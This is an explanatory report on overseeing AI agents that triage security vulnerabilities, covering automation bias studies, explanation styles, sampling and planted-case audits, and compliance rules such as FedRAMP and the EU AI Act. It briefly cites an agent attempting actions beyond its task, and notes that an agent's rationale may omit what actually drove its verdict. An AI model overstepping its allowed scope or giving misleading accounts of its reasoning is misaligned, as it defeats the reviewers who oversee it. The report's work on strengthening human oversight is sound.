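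The results don't settle whether an agent should assign tickets alone. Sola's system found about two people for each resource on average, while a ticket usually needs one responsible person or team. The system uses fixed rules to calculate confidence from the evidence, rather than relying on a number generated by the language model, but Gilat and colleagues don't report how often the system identified the right owner at each confidence level. They tested it in only one company and used language models to judge the evidence. Still, they found no published evaluation method for any of the commercial products they reviewed, including Brinqa's and Datadog's.

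### Learning from accepted assignments

Many of these systems learn from what happens to their suggestions. Ownesty uses people's decisions to accept or reject an owner as training examples, and Datadog's agent uses corrections. This works well if people correct most mistakes; otherwise, the system learns to treat its mistakes as correct.

Suppose an agent assigns 1,000 findings and gets 910 right. Teams send back 60 of the 90 wrong tickets and handle the other 30 themselves. Counting every unreturned ticket as correct gives an accuracy of 94%, when the true figure is 91%. If the next version trains on the same records, it learns 30 wrong owners as correct answers and will probably send similar findings to the same teams with more confidence.

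Ahlgren and colleagues expected a related problem at Facebook, where people who decide on ownership might start to rely on information the system gathered for them. The system would then train on decisions it had helped to shape.

A team can limit this by recording how each owner was chosen. Brinqa's audit log, for example, records whether the software applied a value automatically or a person accepted, overrode or rejected it. The team can then leave automatic assignments out of the training data unless someone has confirmed them. It can also have people assign a small random sample of findings without seeing the agent's suggestion. At 50 findings a month, the team gets 600 independent assignments a year, enough to show whether the agent is becoming more accurate or just repeating its earlier assignments.

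## What human reviewers catch and miss

An engineer reviewing an agent's dismissals may overlook mistakes because of automation bias, the tendency to agree with a machine's verdict even where one would have judged differently alone. The strength of this bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The best measurement of this bias in security work comes from a Microsoft trial, which used phishing emails rather than vulnerabilities.

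### Microsoft's phishing trial

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested an agent that Microsoft sells for sorting emails employees report as suspicious. The 167 participants were security analysts from outside Microsoft, and about a third had more than three years' experience. Each judged 25 real emails as malicious or not malicious from screenshots, message text and attachments. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, with four points for spotting a malicious email and one for clearing a harmless one.

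Bono assigned the analysts at random to three groups. The 52 in the control group saw the emails in random order, with no mention of AI. The 56 in the "aware" group saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, and the emails it called malicious came first. The 59 in the "blind" group saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but didn't know that an agent had produced it.

The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the pool, so Bono planted some. Each queue contained one threat with a fake agent verdict of "not malicious", with reasons borrowed from a similar harmless email, and one harmless email with a fake verdict of "malicious". Bono told the aware group that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts and 80% of its "malicious" verdicts were right, which was true of the queues they saw.

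| Email | What the analyst did | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat, agent says "not malicious" | Missed the threat | 46% | 17% |
| Harmless, agent says "malicious" | Called it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Threat, agent says "malicious" | Called it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent says "not malicious" | Called it harmless | 86% | 65% |

Seeing a wrong "not malicious" verdict made analysts far more likely to miss the threat. With the verdict, 46% (about 26 people) missed it, compared with 17% (about nine people) without it. Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true gap could be roughly 12 to 46 percentage points. Correct "not malicious" verdicts helped the aware group, which wrongly flagged only 14% of those harmless emails, compared with 35% for the control group.

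The differences on "malicious" verdicts were not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that analysts don't accept these verdicts without checking them. Analysts in the treatment group also spent longer on malicious emails, about 2.8 minutes each against 1.9 in the control group. (Bono labels these times as seconds, but they match the totals for the whole queue only if they are minutes.) Still, the trial was too small to rule out that a wrong "malicious" verdict misleads an extra one in five analysts.

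The planted mistakes were probably easier to catch than real ones, which tend to involve harder cases. Bono made the planted ones from ordinary malicious emails, and the control group missed them about as often as it missed the other threats.

The order of the queue may also explain part of the gap. Analysts in the aware group read 20 emails in a row marked "not malicious", which could have made them less careful. The blind group saw the same order without the verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono doesn't report how many planted threats that group missed.

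Some of the agreement was also sensible. Analysts who know that 95% of the verdicts are right, and who earn more for working fast, have good reason to accept most of them. Accepting most vulnerability dismissals would be much less sensible if a wrong dismissal costs over 400 times as much as a review, as in the invented figures used earlier.

### Two conclusions from the same figures

Microsoft's product closes the emails it judges harmless, so analysts never see them. Bono argues that the trial supports this, since analysts would mostly agree with those verdicts. To estimate the effect, Bono combined the aware group's answers on the flagged emails with the agent's verdicts on the rest. By this estimate, analysts would find 6.5 times as many threats per minute as the control group if the agent made no mistakes, and 3.1 times as many if a fifth of the emails were threats and the agent's precision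 and recall were both 80%. In both cases, about 83% of the gain came from prioritizing the queue and skipping the emails the agent had cleared, and the rest came from its verdicts and explanations.

The trial can also support the opposite conclusion, that analysts should review these emails but judge them before seeing the verdict. Suppose the agent calls 100 emails "not malicious" and five of them are threats. If analysts performed as they did in the trial, the averages would be:

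| Arrangement | Threats caught (of 5) | Harmless emails flagged (of 95) |
|---|---|---|
| Close all 100 automatically | 0 | 0 |
| Analyst sees the verdict | 2.7 | 13 |
| Analyst doesn't see the verdict | 4.2 | 33 |

Even analysts who see the verdict catch more than half of the threats that automatic closure would let through. At 1.8 minutes per email, they take three hours to review the 100 emails, or a little over an hour per threat caught.

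Bono found no significant loss of recall from automatic closure compared with analysts working without AI, even with an agent that misses one threat in five. But the trial's figures imply that recall would rise from 70% to about 81% if analysts also reviewed the emails this agent had cleared, and to about 87% if they did so without seeing its verdict.

The case for review is stronger for vulnerabilities. With the invented costs used earlier, reviewing 100 dismissals costs $4,500. If five are wrong and reviewers miss 46% of them, as Microsoft's miss rate would suggest, they catch an average of 2.7 and avoid an expected loss of $54,000. The earlier break-even formula assumed a 20% miss rate, at which review pays for itself if at least one dismissal in 356 is wrong. At 46%, at least one in 240 must be wrong, because reviewers catch fewer of the errors.

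Hiding the verdict also means that somebody has to deal with the 33 harmless emails that analysts flag. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, studied a way to settle disagreements between a person and an AI. Both judge each case independently, and a second person decides if they disagree. The researchers calculated how this would have worked on ten existing datasets, from medical images to fake news, with over 41,000 human decisions. In all ten, it would have been right more often than people who received the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The second person would have had to decide in 22% to 49% of cases.

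When the AI was wrong, this method did about 12 points worse than giving people advice. The second person agreed with the AI's wrong answer slightly more than half the time. People who already had the correct answer kept it 80% of the time when the AI wrongly disagreed. The method still did better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time.

The dismissals that matter most are the ones the AI gets wrong. Whenever an analyst disagrees with a dismissal, it is therefore safer to keep the finding open until someone has tested it than to let a second analyst cast the deciding vote. In Microsoft's control group, an analyst working alone caught 83% of the planted threats. If a second, equally good analyst also had to spot the threat independently, only 69% would stay open.

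### How general the effect is

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a larger drop in a study of breast X-rays by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

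Other experiments have found weaker effects or none. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had little stake in it, while all four that found no bias used experts on tasks similar to their own work. Engineers who review flaws in their own product may therefore do better than Microsoft's participants, who knew the work but weren't protecting their own employer.

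AI advice may also make reviewers less willing to leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people earned money for correct answers. In triage, an engineer who would have asked for a test might close the finding instead.

The language models in *Trusting the Tool* checked false alarms more often than false assurances, and Microsoft's analysts showed a similar pattern. This may be because reviewers have something specific to look for after an alarm but less reason to keep looking after an assurance.

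### Whether explanations help

Explanations can affect accuracy, speed and trust in different ways. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) tested four explanation styles on 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students. Each person sorted 16 simulated alerts, four with each style. The first style showed a confidence bar, and the second showed a written rationale of two or three sentences. The third showed what would have changed the AI's recommendation, such as the sender's address not being on a list of known threats. The fourth combined the confidence bar with an optional rationale.

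| Explanation | Correct decisions | Time per alert | Trust (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence bar | 65% | 18.4 s | 54.2 |
| Written rationale | 71% | 16.7 s | 62.7 |
| What would change the recommendation | 78% | 21.2 s | 71.4 |
| Confidence bar and rationale | 82% | 19.1 s | 77.9 |

People were significantly more accurate with the combined style than with the confidence bar or the rationale alone, but not significantly more accurate than with the style showing what would change the recommendation. They decided fastest with the written rationale, though novices sometimes accepted it uncritically. Rajhans also reports a "trust calibration" score, but it measures how much people trust the system, so a higher score isn't necessarily better.

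These results don't show whether explanations helped people reject wrong verdicts. Rajhans doesn't report separate results for alerts where the AI was wrong, and every participant always had some explanation. The better accuracy could have come from people following correct recommendations more often.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2026), 34 people with programming experience decided whether to accept changes to Python code. Everyone saw an accept-or-reject recommendation, sometimes with review comments and sometimes with further explanations attached to the relevant lines. Trust rose with the amount of explanation, from 3.41 to 3.77 to 3.99 out of 5. Accuracy rose from 67% with the recommendation alone to 89% with comments, but was 77% with the fullest explanation, a difference from 89% that could be chance.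 Average time per change ranged from 148 to 166 seconds, with no significant differences.

The reviewers in that study trusted the fullest explanation most, but they were not most accurate when they used it. Every recommendation matched the project's actual decision, so Gao and colleagues couldn't test whether explanations help people catch incorrect recommendations.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using science and mathematics problems that most participants couldn't solve. The AI's answer was wrong for half of the problems. Each group had 25 people, who earned a bonus for judging the answers correctly.

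| Explanation | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 54% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| A summary of its reasoning | 66% | 51% |

Showing people only arguments for an answer led them to accept more right and wrong answers. Showing them arguments on both sides led them to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, could easily be chance, because each group made only about 100 judgments of wrong answers. People found the one-sided arguments the most helpful, so a team that chooses an explanation style by asking its reviewers may choose badly.

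Security engineers have an advantage over these participants because they can open the code. *Trusting the Tool* cites earlier research in which explanations reduced over-reliance when checking the answer was easier than solving the problem alone. An agent's explanation is therefore most useful when it points to evidence a reviewer can check quickly. Asking the agent for its best argument that the flaw is real also seems worthwhile, since it takes little effort.

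Explanations can make reviews faster. Du and colleagues report that explanations cut the average time to check a scanner warning at Tencent from about ten minutes to three. *LLM-Driven Adaptive Source-Sink Identification and False Positive Mitigation for Static Analysis* (2025) describes a test with 12 professional developers, who took 29 seconds per alert instead of 42. Their trust in the alerts rose from 2.7 to 4.1 out of 5. But reviewers finish sooner whether they check efficiently or simply agree, so a team should measure missed errors before it counts the saved time as a gain.

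### Showing confidence together with the cost of an error

A reviewer who sees a confidence score still has to judge whether it is high enough to act on. Palod and colleagues cite earlier research in which scores helped people calibrate their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, propose showing a recommendation next to the score, based on how harmful each type of error is. If missing an attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, an analyst should escalate any alert with more than a 1/(1 + 10), or 9%, chance of being an attack. An analyst who saw only "12% likely to be an attack" might well close an alert that should be escalated.

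Chowdhury and Tanvir simulated the effect on recorded network traffic. With one of their two detection models, missed attacks fell from 27,400 to 77, while false alarms rose from 12,034 to 18,007. They used no human participants and assumed that analysts escalate every alert above 9%, so the simulation mainly shows that a lower threshold catches more attacks. They have planned an experiment with 40 participants to test whether analysts would follow the recommendation.

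The idea would be easy to apply to dismissals. Instead of "96% likely to be false", which sounds safe, the agent could report "About one in 25 dismissals like this is wrong, and our limit is one in 356." The probability is the same, but comparing it with the limit makes it clear that the reviewer should investigate. The one-in-25 figure has to come from measured error rates.

### Experiments on vulnerabilities

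Nobody seems to have repeated Microsoft's trial with vulnerability findings. In *Helpful or Harmful?*, Biolo, Tezza and colleagues (2026) plan an experiment in which 60 freelance developers repair flaws with and without AI, and hidden tests check whether each flaw is gone. So far they have run only a pilot with eight doctoral students, in which 8 of the 16 repairs made with AI passed all the security tests, against 7 of the 16 made without it. That is far too few repairs to show a difference. The experiment is also limited to repair, where participants already know that a flaw exists.

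*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 sessions in which developers wrote code with an AI assistant. Only two participants caught security problems that nobody had pointed out. One of them saw immediately that the AI's code took the user's identity from the web request, so anyone could edit another person's profile. The other 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. This suggests that a developer's approval is weak evidence that code is safe. It doesn't measure automation bias, because the participants might have missed the same flaws in a colleague's code.

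Approval prompts have a similar weakness. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an agent sometimes tried to do more than its task allowed. People in the human-in-the-loop group saw 238 of these actions in permission prompts and approved 96 (40%).

### Blind second judgments

A team can measure how often its agent is wrong by having some reviewers judge findings from the original report and the code, without seeing the agent's verdict, score or rationale. Reviewers should get accepted and dismissed findings mixed in random order, because a queue of only dismissals would reveal the verdict.

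*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used an AI judge to decide whether reported flaws matched known vulnerabilities. Two doctoral students in security then judged 50 randomly chosen findings without seeing the AI's decisions. They agreed with each other every time and with the AI 48 times. In both disagreements, the AI had rejected a real match. With a sample of 50, the AI's true error rate could still be as high as about 14%.

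Reviewers who have seen an AI agent's verdict can't provide independent evidence of its accuracy. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), on an AI assistant in a security operations center, points out that the assistant's reasoning influenced the analysts, so they couldn't judge its accuracy independently. The paper suggests hiring other analysts to redo some tickets.

After recording a blind judgment, the reviewer can read the agent's rationale and revise the decision. The team should keep both answers. If the reviewer changes the answer from "real" to "false", a colleague should check whether the rationale contained new evidence or was merely convincing.

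A second AI can do some of the review if it judges separately. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* describes a system in which one agent proposes a verdict on an alert, another challenges it from a separate context, and a third decides. The third agent corrected 31 wrong proposals without reversing a correct one. The system missed 3.1% of attack alerts, while the simpler designs missed at least 40.4%, and it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. Its designers had studied failures on the same alerts, so it may do worse on new ones.

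### Random samples of accepted decisions

Blind reviewers also need to check a random sample of the decisions that took effect without review. Checking only low-confidence decisions would miss mistakes the agent made with high confidence.

If 2% of the accepted decisions are wrong, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains no errors is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance that it contains at least one error is therefore about 87%.

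The reviewer also has to recognize the error. The chance of finding at least one error falls to 81% if reviewers miss 17% of errors, as Microsoft's control group did, and to 66% if they miss 46%, as the analysts who saw the verdict did.

A sample of 100 decisions is too small for the strictest limits. If one dismissal in 356 is wrong, the sample has only about a 25% chance of containing an error. Raising that chance to 87% would take about 720 decisions, which the team can collect over several months. Checking 25 decisions a week is also better than checking 100 at the end of the month, because the team can reopen wrongly dismissed findings sooner. At a 2% error rate, the first week's sample has a 40% chance of containing an error.

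Teams need to sample dismissals, acceptances and merges separately, since their error rates and the consequences of those errors differ. For a merge, the reviewer should see the original findings side by side. When reviewers find a wrong decision in a sample, the team should also search for others based on the same reasoning.

### Planted test cases

Teams can use random samples to measure the agent's errors and planted cases to measure how many of those errors reviewers miss. Microsoft's method also works here. The team takes a confirmed flaw, changes the agent's verdict to "false" and attaches a plausible rationale from a similar dismissal. It then puts the case in the normal approval queue, where reviewers see the verdict. The planted cases should also include some of the agent's real past mistakes.

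If reviewers miss 10 of 50 planted cases, their true miss rate is probably between 10% and 34%. A sample of 50 gives an imprecise estimate, but it is large enough to reveal a problem on a team whose reviewers actually miss 46%. The team needs a private list of the planted cases so that nobody closes a real ticket or sends a developer to fix a flaw that no longer exists.

Reviewers should know that some cases are planted, but not which ones. In *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people using AI agents, controlled exposure to failures made participants more cautious. Reviewers can become too cautious, so the team should also track how often they overturn correct dismissals.

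### Enough hours

Suppose an agent dismisses 1,000 findings and accepts 300 each month without review. A reasonable month of checks might look like this, with invented figures:

| Check | Findings | Time each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of dismissals | 100 | 30 minutes | 50 |
| Random sample of acceptances | 30 | 30 minutes | 15 |
| Planted wrong dismissals | 20 | 30 minutes | 10 |
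| Tests after a disagreement | 15 | 1 hour | 15 |
| Total | | | 90 |

This takes one engineer a little over half a working month, while reviewing all 1,000 dismissals would take 500 hours. The sample of accepted findings can be smaller because developers usually notice false ones themselves.

If the team gives an engineer one working day for the 100 dismissals, each gets less than five minutes. The engineer will mostly rely on first impressions, so finding no mistakes will be very little evidence that the dismissals were right. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described giving up on reviewing what their agents did because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. Repeated approvals may reflect habit or tiredness rather than growing trust, according to the study. A team short of time should check fewer findings but check them properly, and let the agent make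 fewer decisions alone until the team can check more.

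## What auditors, regulators and boards require

Auditors, regulators and board members may also want to know why a team lets an agent's decisions stand without review. They often ask for an "explanation", which can mean an account of how the model works, the reasons for one decision, or evidence that the company controls the process and that someone is accountable for it. Most security rules require evidence of control and accountability, and a few require reasons for particular decisions. None of the main ones requires a company to explain how its triage model works.

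### Three kinds of explanation

Suppose an agent dismisses the earlier warning about the Java program because the value the program runs is harmless. To explain the model, the company would have to show how billions of numerical parameters turned the code into that verdict, which nobody can yet do fully for a large language model. The agent's written rationale doesn't show this, because the same model wrote it and may have left out what led to the verdict.

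Explaining the decision is much easier. The company points to the line of code that fetches the harmless value, and an engineer can check it in minutes without knowing anything about the model.

To show control, the company has to say who allowed the agent to dismiss such findings, within what limits, how often its dismissals are wrong, and what happens when one is. Even a perfect explanation of one dismissal isn't evidence that later ones will be correct. Researchers also can't learn from a low error rate why the company rejected a particular report.

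### Card payments: ranking flaws by risk

Companies that store, process or transmit card data must follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which card companies and banks impose by contract. Under requirement 6.3.1, a company must rank vulnerabilities by risk and identify at least those that are high-risk or critical in its own environment. The company may set its own rankings instead of accepting outside ones, according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *What are the expectations for entities when assigning risk rankings to vulnerabilities*.

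A company could let an agent rank vulnerabilities under PCI DSS, but the ranking affects what the company must do. It must fix critical and high-risk flaws that its internal scans find, but only has to "address" lower-ranked ones, for example by disabling the affected service. If the agent wrongly ranks a high-risk flaw as medium, the company no longer has to fix it. The company must also install patches for critical vulnerabilities within a month of their release. In *PCI DSS Vulnerability Management*, Camejo (2024) counts ten other requirements that refer to the ranking requirement, 6.3.1.

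The company justifies its handling of lower-ranked flaws in a targeted risk analysis, a document tied to one specific requirement. Under version 4.0 of the standard, as reproduced in SECURITM's *Requirement 12.3*, the company identifies the assets, the threats, and the factors that make an attack more likely or more harmful, and justifies how its chosen process reduces the risk. It reviews the analysis at least once a year. According to Tevora's *The Questions Surrounding PCI Requirement 12.3.1*, the requirement is much more specific than the general annual risk assessment that teams often assume covers it.

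This requirement is about control. A company that relies on an agent's rankings would be wise to include in the analysis how often the agent ranks flaws too low, but the analysis doesn't have to justify every ranking or explain the model.

### Cloud services for the US government

FedRAMP, the US government's program for certifying cloud services that federal agencies use, has the most detailed rules on triage. They become mandatory on December 7, 2026. Providers that don't comply by then can keep their certification under a corrective action plan until March 7, 2027, after which FedRAMP will revoke it (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP had planned to make the rules mandatory in June 2027 but brought the date forward after the US cybersecurity agency CISA ordered federal agencies to prioritize security updates by risk.

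FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) requires providers to evaluate whether each detected vulnerability is likely to be exploitable, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet, and how badly an attack would affect federal agencies. Providers must also assume that attackers can automate an attack unless they have evidence to the contrary. FedRAMP recommends, but does not require, checking for false positives and grouping related vulnerabilities.

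An agent's answers to these questions affect how soon the provider should act. FedRAMP rates the potential impact on agencies from N1 to N5 and divides providers into classes. The recommended times to reduce the impact for Class C, the second strictest, are:

| Potential impact | Exploitable and reachable from the internet | Exploitable but not reachable from the internet | Not likely exploitable |
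|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 2 days | 4 days | 16 days |
| N4 | 4 days | 8 days | 64 days |
| N3 | 16 days | 32 days | 128 days |
| N2 | 48 days | 128 days | 192 days |

If an agent wrongly judges an internet-reachable N4 flaw unlikely to be exploitable, the recommended time rises from four days to 64. A Class C provider may also fail to report the flaw, because FedRAMP recommends that these providers treat such flaws as reportable incidents if they are exploitable. FedRAMP warns that recklessly or deliberately rating vulnerabilities as unlikely to be exploitable will count against a provider's certification.

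FedRAMP requires providers to report their vulnerability work at least monthly. Each report must include when and how they detected each vulnerability, when they finished evaluating it, the results and the final outcome. Providers must also explain why a vulnerability is overdue or why they have accepted it. Accepted vulnerabilities include any that they won't fully mitigate or fix within 192 days. The required contents don't include an explanation for false positives, though FedRAMP can demand further details during a review or investigation. FedRAMP also recommends that agencies generally review only overdue and accepted vulnerabilities rated N3 or higher, so an agency is unlikely to notice if a provider wrongly dismisses a vulnerability.

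FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) requires providers to treat failures in their own detection and response process as vulnerabilities. If a sample shows that an agent has been dismissing real access-control flaws, the provider would have to track and fix the agent's failure as well as the flaws. Outdated descriptions of security controls also count as vulnerabilities, so a provider whose documents say that an engineer reviews every dismissal has one to fix if an agent now closes findings alone.

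Neither set of rules mentions AI. They recommend automation without distinguishing AI agents from tools that follow fixed rules, and they don't require a provider to explain a model.

### What one assessor asked for

Individual assessors may want more than the rules require. Endor Labs' *FedRAMP 2026 vulnerability rules make reachability a requirement* describes what was needed to defend false-positive decisions in a case involving Fortreum, an assessment company. The tool had to distinguish "we can't determine reachability" from "we're confident this is not reachable". A finding that code was unreachable had to hold for every source, not just the internet. The tool also had to warn the team if a code change made the flaw reachable again.

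These are good conditions for any agent that dismisses findings. The first would prevent a failed investigation from counting as a dismissal, and the third would catch outdated dismissals. A team can test all three by giving the tool cases with known answers, without knowing how the model works.

The 2026 rules require every provider to evaluate exploitability and internet reachability, but they don't require a tool that meets these three conditions. They only recommend checking for false positives and meeting the deadlines of 2 to 14 days for evaluating a vulnerability. Endor Labs, which sells reachability analysis, therefore overstates the rules when it claims that the conditions match almost exactly what they demand of every provider. Before buying a product because of the rules, a provider should ask its own assessor what evidence would be enough.

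### SOC 2 and ISO 27001

Most software companies are more likely to deal with SOC 2 or ISO 27001. Both are voluntary, but customers often insist on them. In a SOC 2 examination, an accounting firm reports on a company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 2 report covers whether the controls worked over a period, often several months to a year. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security, and companies can be certified against it. Its 2022 edition includes a control under which a company obtains information about technical vulnerabilities, evaluates its exposure and takes appropriate action.

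Neither sets an accuracy level for triage or requires an explanation of an AI model. An auditor typically reads the company's procedure and checks a sample of tickets to see whether staff followed it. If the procedure requires an engineer to approve every dismissal, the auditor will look for the approvals. If it lets an agent dismiss certain findings alone, the auditor will probably want to see who authorized that, which findings it covers and whether the team carried out the checks it promised.

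A clean audit is weak evidence that the dismissals were right. If an auditor selects 25 dismissed tickets and finds the required approval on each, that shows only that somebody clicked the button. Even if the auditor had reinvestigated all 25 findings and found no mistakes, the agent's true error rate could still be as high as 11%. The company in the earlier invented example needs fewer than one wrong dismissal in 356, so the audit can't replace its security team's own tests.

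### Reporting deadlines under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act regulates the security of products with digital elements, which include software and connected devices. Most of it applies from December 11, 2027, but its reporting duties have applied since September 11, 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act Incident Reporting Requirements Now Apply To Manufacturers*, these duties apply to manufacturers of products sold in the EU, wherever they are based, and cover products already on the market.

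A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must:

1. send an early warning within 24 hours;
2. send a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware;
3. send a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available.

The reports go through a single platform to a national incident response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The platform went live in September (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*). Manufacturers must also tell affected users, and they must report severe security incidents on a similar schedule.

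Most wrong dismissals won't cause a manufacturer to miss these deadlines, because a flaw without evidence of exploitation doesn't have to be reported, however serious it is. But the manufacturer could miss a deadline if an agent dismisses a report that contains such evidence, such as a report from a customer who found an intruder and attached the logs.

It is unclear when the clock would start in that case. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* explains that, under European Commission guidance, a manufacturer becomes aware once it has "a reasonable degree of certainty" after an initial assessment, which it must carry out as soon as possible. Suppose the customer's report arrives at 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent dismisses it within minutes, and an engineer finds the mistake on Thursday afternoon. The manufacturer could argue that it became aware on Thursday. A regulator might reply that a proper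 assessment would have confirmed the exploitation on Monday, so the first two deadlines had already passed.

Even a correct merge can cause this problem. The customer's report may describe a flaw that the company already has on file as unexploited. If the agent links the report to the existing record, staff may miss the fact that somebody is now exploiting the flaw. Any finding with evidence of an actual attack should therefore go straight to a person, whatever the agent's confidence and even if the flaw is already known.

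The reports describe the product, the vulnerability and the company's response. They don't have to explain how an AI model triaged the finding, though a company that reported late because the finding was dismissed would probably have to explain the dismissal.

### Whether the EU AI Act reaches a triage agent

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Under Article 14, the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, watch for automation bias, and override or stop it. These duties probably don't apply to an agent that handles only security flaws, though they would be relevant to one that dismisses findings.

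The duties for high-risk systems also don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety laws, such as radio equipment.

The most obvious way for a triage agent to become high-risk is through use in critical infrastructure, such as on the software that controls an electricity grid. But Annex III of the EU AI Act covers only "safety components" of that infrastructure, and recital 55 treats components intended solely for cybersecurity separately. Recitals help to interpret a law but aren't binding. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) makes the same distinction and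 gives the example of a system that monitors a power grid's networks for intruders, which isn't high-risk. The law firm McCann FitzGerald reads the draft the same way in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*. The Commission's website also lists AI for managing trouble tickets as outside the category.

The exclusion covers systems used *solely* for cybersecurity, so an agent that could also shut down a pump or a power line might not qualify. The guidelines are still a draft. The Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*.

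The draft also came out in May, two months before the July regulation changed the definition of a safety component. The new definition covers a component whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or whose failure endangers people or property. The draft excludes components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties, and attackers are third parties. A pure triage agent is therefore unlikely to be a safety component, even though its failure could arguably endanger people or property if it dismissed a flaw in a grid controller. An infrastructure operator should still check the final guidelines.

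Product safety law is less likely to make a triage agent high-risk. It can make AI high-risk when it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift, but a triage agent that reads the manufacturer's code and tickets normally isn't part of the product it checks.

### Assigning findings to named people

Assigning vulnerabilities to owners could bring a triage agent under the AI Act in a different way. Annex III includes AI that allocates tasks "based on individual behaviour or personal traits", as reproduced by SpringLex (2024). The European Commission's *Employment* gives the example of a law firm whose AI distributes cases using a score based on lawyers' billing hours, turnaround times and responsiveness to emails. The Commission considers this system high-risk.

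An agent that sends a finding to whichever team the inventory lists as the owner doesn't evaluate individual engineers. An agent that chooses the engineer with the fastest repair times looks much more like the law firm's system. The Commission's examples don't settle whether an agent that suggests whoever changed the code most recently is high-risk, but the case is weaker because the agent uses a fact about someone's work without evaluating how well they did it.

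Having a manager approve each assignment might not exempt the system. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare a decision, but under the draft guidelines, recommending a specific answer goes beyond preparation. The exemption also doesn't apply if the system profiles people, for instance by evaluating their performance. A company can avoid most of the uncertainty by assigning findings to teams and letting each team choose the engineer.

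If an agent became high-risk in this way, the Act could also give affected employees a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main reasons for that decision. The explanation would cover a single decision about who got the work, not whether the flaw was real.

The AI Act already requires companies that use AI, including ordinary triage agents, to take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with it. The July regulation softened this duty and clarified that companies don't have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge. Companies could sensibly meet the duty by teaching reviewers how often the agent is wrong, and on which kinds of flaw.

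### NIST and ISO 42001

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework distinguishes transparency (what happened in a system), explainability (how the system reached a decision) and interpretability (why it reached that decision, and what the result means to the user). It treats explainability as one of several qualities of trustworthy AI, along with others such as accuracy and accountability. A company that follows the framework therefore doesn't have to accept explanations in place of measured error rates.

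In December 2025, NIST also published a preliminary draft of a profile that applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. The draft covers both using AI for defense and protecting AI systems. It too is guidance, though a contract or a regulator can make NIST documents binding on particular companies.

ISO 42001, published in 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 27001. A company that seeks certification has to assess the risks and effects of its AI systems, assign responsibilities and monitor performance. The standard also includes controls for keeping event logs and informing users. It mainly requires a company to show that it has its AI systems under control, so an auditor would ask whether the company assessed the agent's risks and acted on the results. A certificate doesn't mean that the agent dismisses the right findings.

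### Do auditors demand "explainable AI"?

Auditors sometimes demand reasons for particular decisions, but they rarely demand an explanation of how the AI model works.

| Rule or standard | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Explain the model? | Explain a decision? | Show control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Companies handling card data, by contract | In force | No | Justify how lower-ranked flaws are handled | Yes |
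| FedRAMP vulnerability rules | Cloud providers certified for federal use | Mandatory from December 7 | No | Yes, for accepted and overdue flaws | Yes |
| SOC 2 and ISO 27001 | Companies that adopt them, often for customers | Voluntary | No | Auditors may ask about sampled tickets | Yes |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting duties | Manufacturers of digital products sold in the EU | In force since September 11 | No | Describe the flaw, but not the triage | Meet the deadlines |
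| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Providers and users of high-risk AI | Postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Its capabilities and limits | In some cases, to people affected | Yes |
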